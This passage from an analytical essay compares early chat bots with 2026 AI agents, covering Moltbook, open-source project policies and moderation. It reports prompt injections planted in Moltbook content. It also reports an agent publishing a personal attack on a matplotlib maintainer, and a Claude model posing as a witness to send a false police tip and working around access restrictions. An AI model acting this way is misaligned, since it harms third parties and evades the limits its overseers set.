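| Range of action | Usually one game, channel or text world | Can write code, publish articles and fill in forms on many sites | No |
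| Predictability to the owner | Mostly high, apart from programming errors | The owner sets the aim and the agent chooses the steps | Only in part |
| Ability to coordinate | Shared lists and scripts that someone had prepared | Can also act on one another's messages in plain language | Partly; the old methods still work |
| Motive | Amusement, service, control of a channel, money | Much the same for owners, plus companies' tests | Largely |

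OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to its user's accounts and messaging apps, did much to make agents easier to run. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* credits it with making agents available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message, without writing code. Many people on IRC also ran bots that somebody else had written, so agents differ from the old bots in this respect only by degree.

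### Five predictions

The history of the old bots suggests five predictions about AI agents. Each comes with a result that would count against it.

1. *Conversation will stop being a useful test, and hosts will turn to identity and account history.* This fails if hosts can still pick out agents by what they write, or if they don't adopt the other checks.
2. *Communities will keep agents that are useful, restrained and traceable to an owner.* This fails if they turn such agents away as readily as any others.
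3. *Profit will decide how many agents a place attracts.* This fails if agents are just as numerous where there is nothing to earn.
4. *Voluntary rules will weaken once breaking them pays.* This fails if people go on obeying as the rewards for cheating grow.
5. *Suspicion will fall on real people.* This fails if accusations are nearly always correct.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site laid out like Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only. People could read it but were not supposed to post. Every account was meant to be a program, so readers wanted to know which ones had a person behind them, the opposite of a MUD player's problem.

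It was hard to count the agents on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site claimed 1.5 million, but security researchers who found its database unprotected saw that about 17,000 human accounts ran them all, an average of 88 each. One person could register any number of agents. The homepage later claimed more than 2.8 million, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), and linking an agent to a human operator was optional. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts, which suggests that most registered agents did nothing. Meta acquired the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

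People could also pose as agents. The unprotected database let anyone write under any agent's name. Agents had to solve a CAPTCHA before posting, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model.

Li tried to separate the agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting, using only the times of their posts. An OpenClaw agent typically wakes every four hours or more, reads the site and decides whether to write something. A person can prompt it at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured the irregularity with

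CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent whose gaps between posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell in the autonomous group and 54.8 per cent in the human-influenced group, with the rest in between.

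These proportions are less certain than their decimal places make them look. Li acknowledges that an agent might also post irregularly because of its configured personality or trouble with its computer. The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the next six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that people were running them. But Li also explains a surge of regular agents over the next few days by saying they needed no manual reconfiguration, and the two explanations can't both be right.

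The posts that made Moltbook famous seem to have come mostly from people. Newspapers reported that agents had claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared themselves hostile to humanity. Li traced six such themes to their earliest posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also describes "a huge amount of clearly human activity" on the site.

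Collectively, the agents behaved somewhat like people in some respects. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that a few posts drew most of the attention and that interest in a post faded with time, as on human forums. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others. But upvotes were distributed extremely unequally. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of them.

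The agents also made few lasting connections. Li reports that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks. The agents of early 2026 mostly commented and moved on, which helps hosts that read activity logs.

Some of the text on Moltbook was hostile to the agents reading it. Li cites a study by Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6 per cent of the content. A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow the writer's instructions instead of its owner's. If an agent reads 50 items chosen at random, the chance that it meets at least one is

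1 − 0.974⁵⁰ ≈ 73%

An agent may read an instruction without obeying it. But *When Agents Talk* warns that a few people could use such instructions to affect large numbers of agents at once, often without the owners' knowledge. An Eggdrop bot could have a backdoor, but nobody could persuade it to work against its owner.

### From conversation to identity

The best supported prediction is that conversation would become a less useful test. On Moltbook, Li's search for promotional phrases and similar signs in the text did not predict which agents posted regularly, so Li relied on timing, much as MUD players had relied on the WHO list. The text search was crude, however, and readers can still recognise some agents by their style. Willison (2026) called one agent's contribution to a software project "clearly AI generated", although the row of crustacean emoji in the agent's profile was also a giveaway.

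Large platforms have begun trying to establish which accounts are human. In May 2025, soon after the Zurich experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would need to know whether its users were human. It would use outside services to check, so that Reddit would not have to learn anyone's name. Discord, a chat platform popular with game players, labels the bots that developers register and forbids users to automate ordinary accounts.

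A person can pass an identity check and then hand the account to an agent, as with a CAPTCHA at login. Honest users also have to trust somebody with sensitive documents. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, which the supplier used to handle disputes about age.

Small communities may be unable to verify that their members are human. In November 2026, a forum moderator asked for advice after removing a new member's post that looked AI-written. The member had protested, and several new accounts had then appeared in support. In reply, computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026) recommends writing a short policy and deleting posts and accounts confidently. It advises moderators to admit that they can only do their best to identify human writing, and calls any process for validating people "not sustainable".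 The evidence so far suggests that conversation is failing everywhere as a test of whether someone is human, but only hosts with money are replacing it with proof of identity.

### Agents in open-source projects

Open-source software projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, which volunteers review. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, built with OpenClaw, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, turned it down because the project required a person to be involved in new contributions.

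The agent replied with a post on its own website in which it accused Shambaugh by name of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had rejected the code because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its post and not to the full discussion. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and then withdrew it.

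Shambaugh rejected the agent's code before the attack, under a matplotlib rule that would also have kept out a polite agent with a well-known owner. Judging by the conditions that helped Julia and Cobot to stay, we would have expected matplotlib to reject this agent anyway, because nobody could say at first who owned it and it had shown no restraint, but those were not the grounds for the rejection. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) quotes matplotlib's guide, which forbids external AI tools from "directly interacting with the project", and finds no other policy in its sample that both explicitly banned agent accounts and set out consequences.

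Shambaugh rejected the agent's code mainly because the task was meant for teaching. He wanted a beginner to have the experience of fixing the problem, so he had spent longer describing it and measuring the possible gain than the fix would have taken. The agent's code was useless for that purpose even if it worked. (The project later decided that the improvement was too fragile to adopt from anyone.) Julia's directions were useful on a MUD because players wanted to get somewhere, but they would have spoiled the game for players who wanted to learn the map.

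Other projects mostly object to agents that run without a person supervising them. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of AI policies in popular projects, found that 13.8 per cent disallowed autonomous agents. The policy of Starship, a tool for programmers, prohibits any "unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop". Libera.Chat's rules for language-model bots reflect a similar view.

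An agent called Ember left a thoughtful comment under Shambaugh's post, identifying itself as an AI agent and saying that its human had posted it. The comment stayed up, although one reader replied that nobody was reading "this AI generated slop". Another said that he had read it and saw some value in doing so.

The prediction that communities will keep useful, restrained and traceable agents is therefore only partly right. Having an owner helps an agent a great deal, since many rules depend on whether it has one. But some communities exist so that people can do something themselves, and they won't admit an agent however well it behaves.

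### Money, curiosity and free accounts

The software project curl, which makes a tool for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 1 February 2026. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, AI-generated reports had pushed submissions to about eight times the normal rate, and none of them proved genuine, compared with at least 15 per cent before.

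This looks like a clear case of money attracting automation, but the senders weren't making any. Someone who sends a report gains on average if

p × B > c

where p is the chance that the report is genuine, B is the payment and c is the cost of producing it. With p at zero, no payment is large enough. The senders must have overestimated their chances, which is easy to do when a report costs almost nothing to produce. It would help to know whether the reports stopped when the payments did, but the study doesn't give a later figure.

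Moltbook is harder to reconcile with the prediction, because free accounts and curiosity were evidently enough to fill it. More than 150,000 agents registered in its first three days, though they had no obvious way to earn money by discussing philosophy there. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), based on interviews with owners, found that some were curious about what might develop among the agents. The person who ran MJ Rathbun also called it a social experiment.

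AI agents may not keep a community full. Of 629 agents that Li classed as autonomous in the early days, 474 posted nothing in the following period. Promoters were more persistent. Promotional posts rose from 13 per cent of the total at the start to 28 per cent after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. A single burst of activity could still swamp everybody else. Four accounts, which Li thinks one person controlled, wrote 32 per cent of all the comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. Their comments varied more than other accounts' did, which is some evidence against a single owner.

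Profit seems to be a better guide to which bots stay than to how many arrive. Hosts have to deal with them either way. Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that agents filled a German wiki with messages faster than its administrator could delete them. Researchers linked the agents to OpenAI, although the company had not confirmed this.

### Rules that agents are asked to obey

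Some projects now address agents directly. The guidelines of DSPy, a tool for building AI programs, tell any agent reading them not to submit changes, and those of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, tell fully autonomous agents not to contribute. Like robots.txt, these instructions work only if an agent reads them and chooses to comply.

Moltbook's rule against human posters broke down almost at once. A cryptocurrency whose appeal rested on the idea of conscious machines rose by 1,800 per cent, according to Li, so people could make money by breaking the rule with a startling post. But that incentive existed from the start, so we can't tell whether people would have obeyed the rule without it. Cloudflare's disputed charge against Perplexity also fits the prediction. Smogon's register could provide a better test once it opens, because owners who want their bots at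 the top of a ladder have a reason not to register them.

So the prediction is plausible but unproven. It also doesn't cover rule-breaking that makes nobody money. MJ Rathbun's owner earned nothing from the code the agent sent to matplotlib, and several of the owners who broke Libera.Chat's rules seem to have misunderstood them.

### Real people under suspicion

New rules give hosts more chances to accuse people wrongly. Matplotlib's maintainers, for instance, say in their guide that they will "flag and reject low-value contributions that we believe are AI generated". They could mistake the work of a beginner who writes clumsy code or stiff English for AI output and reject it.

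The moderator who wrote to computer etiquette faced the same difficulty. New accounts that all appear at once to defend one member look like bots, but friends the member had complained to would look much the same. The advice to delete the accounts and let anybody wrongly removed get in touch is sensible for a volunteer with little time, though it leaves any real friends to prove that they aren't bots.

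Neither source documents anyone being wrongly removed, and nobody has published an error rate for moderators who judge AI writing. The *Second Life* resident suspected of being a bot was only asked about it. The prediction rests mainly on the arithmetic of false positives when bots are rare and on Yee's stories of wrongly accused players. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but they don't show how common mistakes now are.

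### What no owner intended

The strongest argument against the analogy between old bots and AI agents is that an agent may do something that nobody scripted and that serves nobody's purpose. In that case, its owner's motives and promises don't help much in predicting what it will do. An old bot did what its owner or the author of its program had written, so someone who wanted to know what a gold-farming bot would do next could ask what its owner wanted and look at the script.

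MJ Rathbun may be an example. Shambaugh considered two explanations for its attack on him. Somebody might have told the agent to retaliate, or the attack might have resulted from its "soul" document, a file describing an OpenClaw agent's personality. The standard file includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, and the agent can rewrite it. Shambaugh reports that the owner later came forward anonymously. The owner could not say which version of the model had added or altered lines such as "Don't stand down", and guessed that the file had changed after the agent joined Moltbook. The owner has an obvious reason to blame the program, but if this account is true, the owner no longer knew what instructions the agent was following.

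A clearer example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. During a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, saying it might know something about a case. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) says the model posed as a person with knowledge of the killing.

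The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police learned of it only 81 days after the model sent it, when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police replied that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information.

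Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes other cases. For example, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic put most of this down to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company judged the real-world effects minimal and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

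Anthropic earned nothing from any of these actions. A host relying on the record of the old bots would have looked for someone who stood to profit from a false murder tip, but no such person existed.

### Owners surprised in the 1990s

Defenders of the analogy can answer that the old bots surprised their owners too. The writer Charles Stross has said that a web crawler he wrote accidentally overloaded Martijn Koster's server before Koster proposed robots.txt. Years later, Tay's first day on Twitter certainly did not go as Microsoft had planned. The Barney Bots are a weaker example, because nobody knows who released them or whether that person was pleased.

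This also helps explain the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic had told a model to make up tasks for random live web pages and perform them, and some web pages have forms that send reports to the police. No one at the company intended a false tip, but somebody might have foreseen one, just as the author of a crawler might have foreseen that fast, repeated requests would overload a small server.

*When Agents Talk* has a useful term for the position in between, "delegated agency". It applies the term to Moltbook's agents because a person decides what an agent is like and which subjects it takes up, while the program produces the particular actions. In the interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, one owner's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". Owners had configured their agents to talk about themselves in such ways, so the remark is weak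 evidence of how the agent worked, but it does describe what most owners seem to have arranged.

The reply succeeds on the question of responsibility. Stross was still responsible for his crawler even though what happened was an accident, and an owner who gives a program wider powers has more reason to watch it. Rules that hold owners to account therefore carry over fairly well from the old bots to AI agents.

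It succeeds less well as a reply about prediction. A runaway crawler did the thing its author had written, too fast or too often, and the author could find the fault in the code and remove it. An agent can take an action of a kind that nobody had listed, and there may be no single line to correct. A host also learns less from watching it. Players who had seen Julia deliver a few dozen messages could be fairly sure how it would deliver the next. Suppose instead that a host watches an agent through 300 sessions without trouble. If the agent misbehaves in a fraction r of sessions, independently, the chance of seeing no trouble is

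(1 − r)³⁰⁰

which is still about 5 per cent when r is 1 in 100. The host can therefore be reasonably confident only that the agent misbehaves in fewer than 1 session in 100. If a thousand copies each run one session a day, that leaves room for nearly ten incidents daily. And the 300 sessions count for less if the owner switches to a new model, the agent rewrites its own instructions or a stranger's post contains some of its own.
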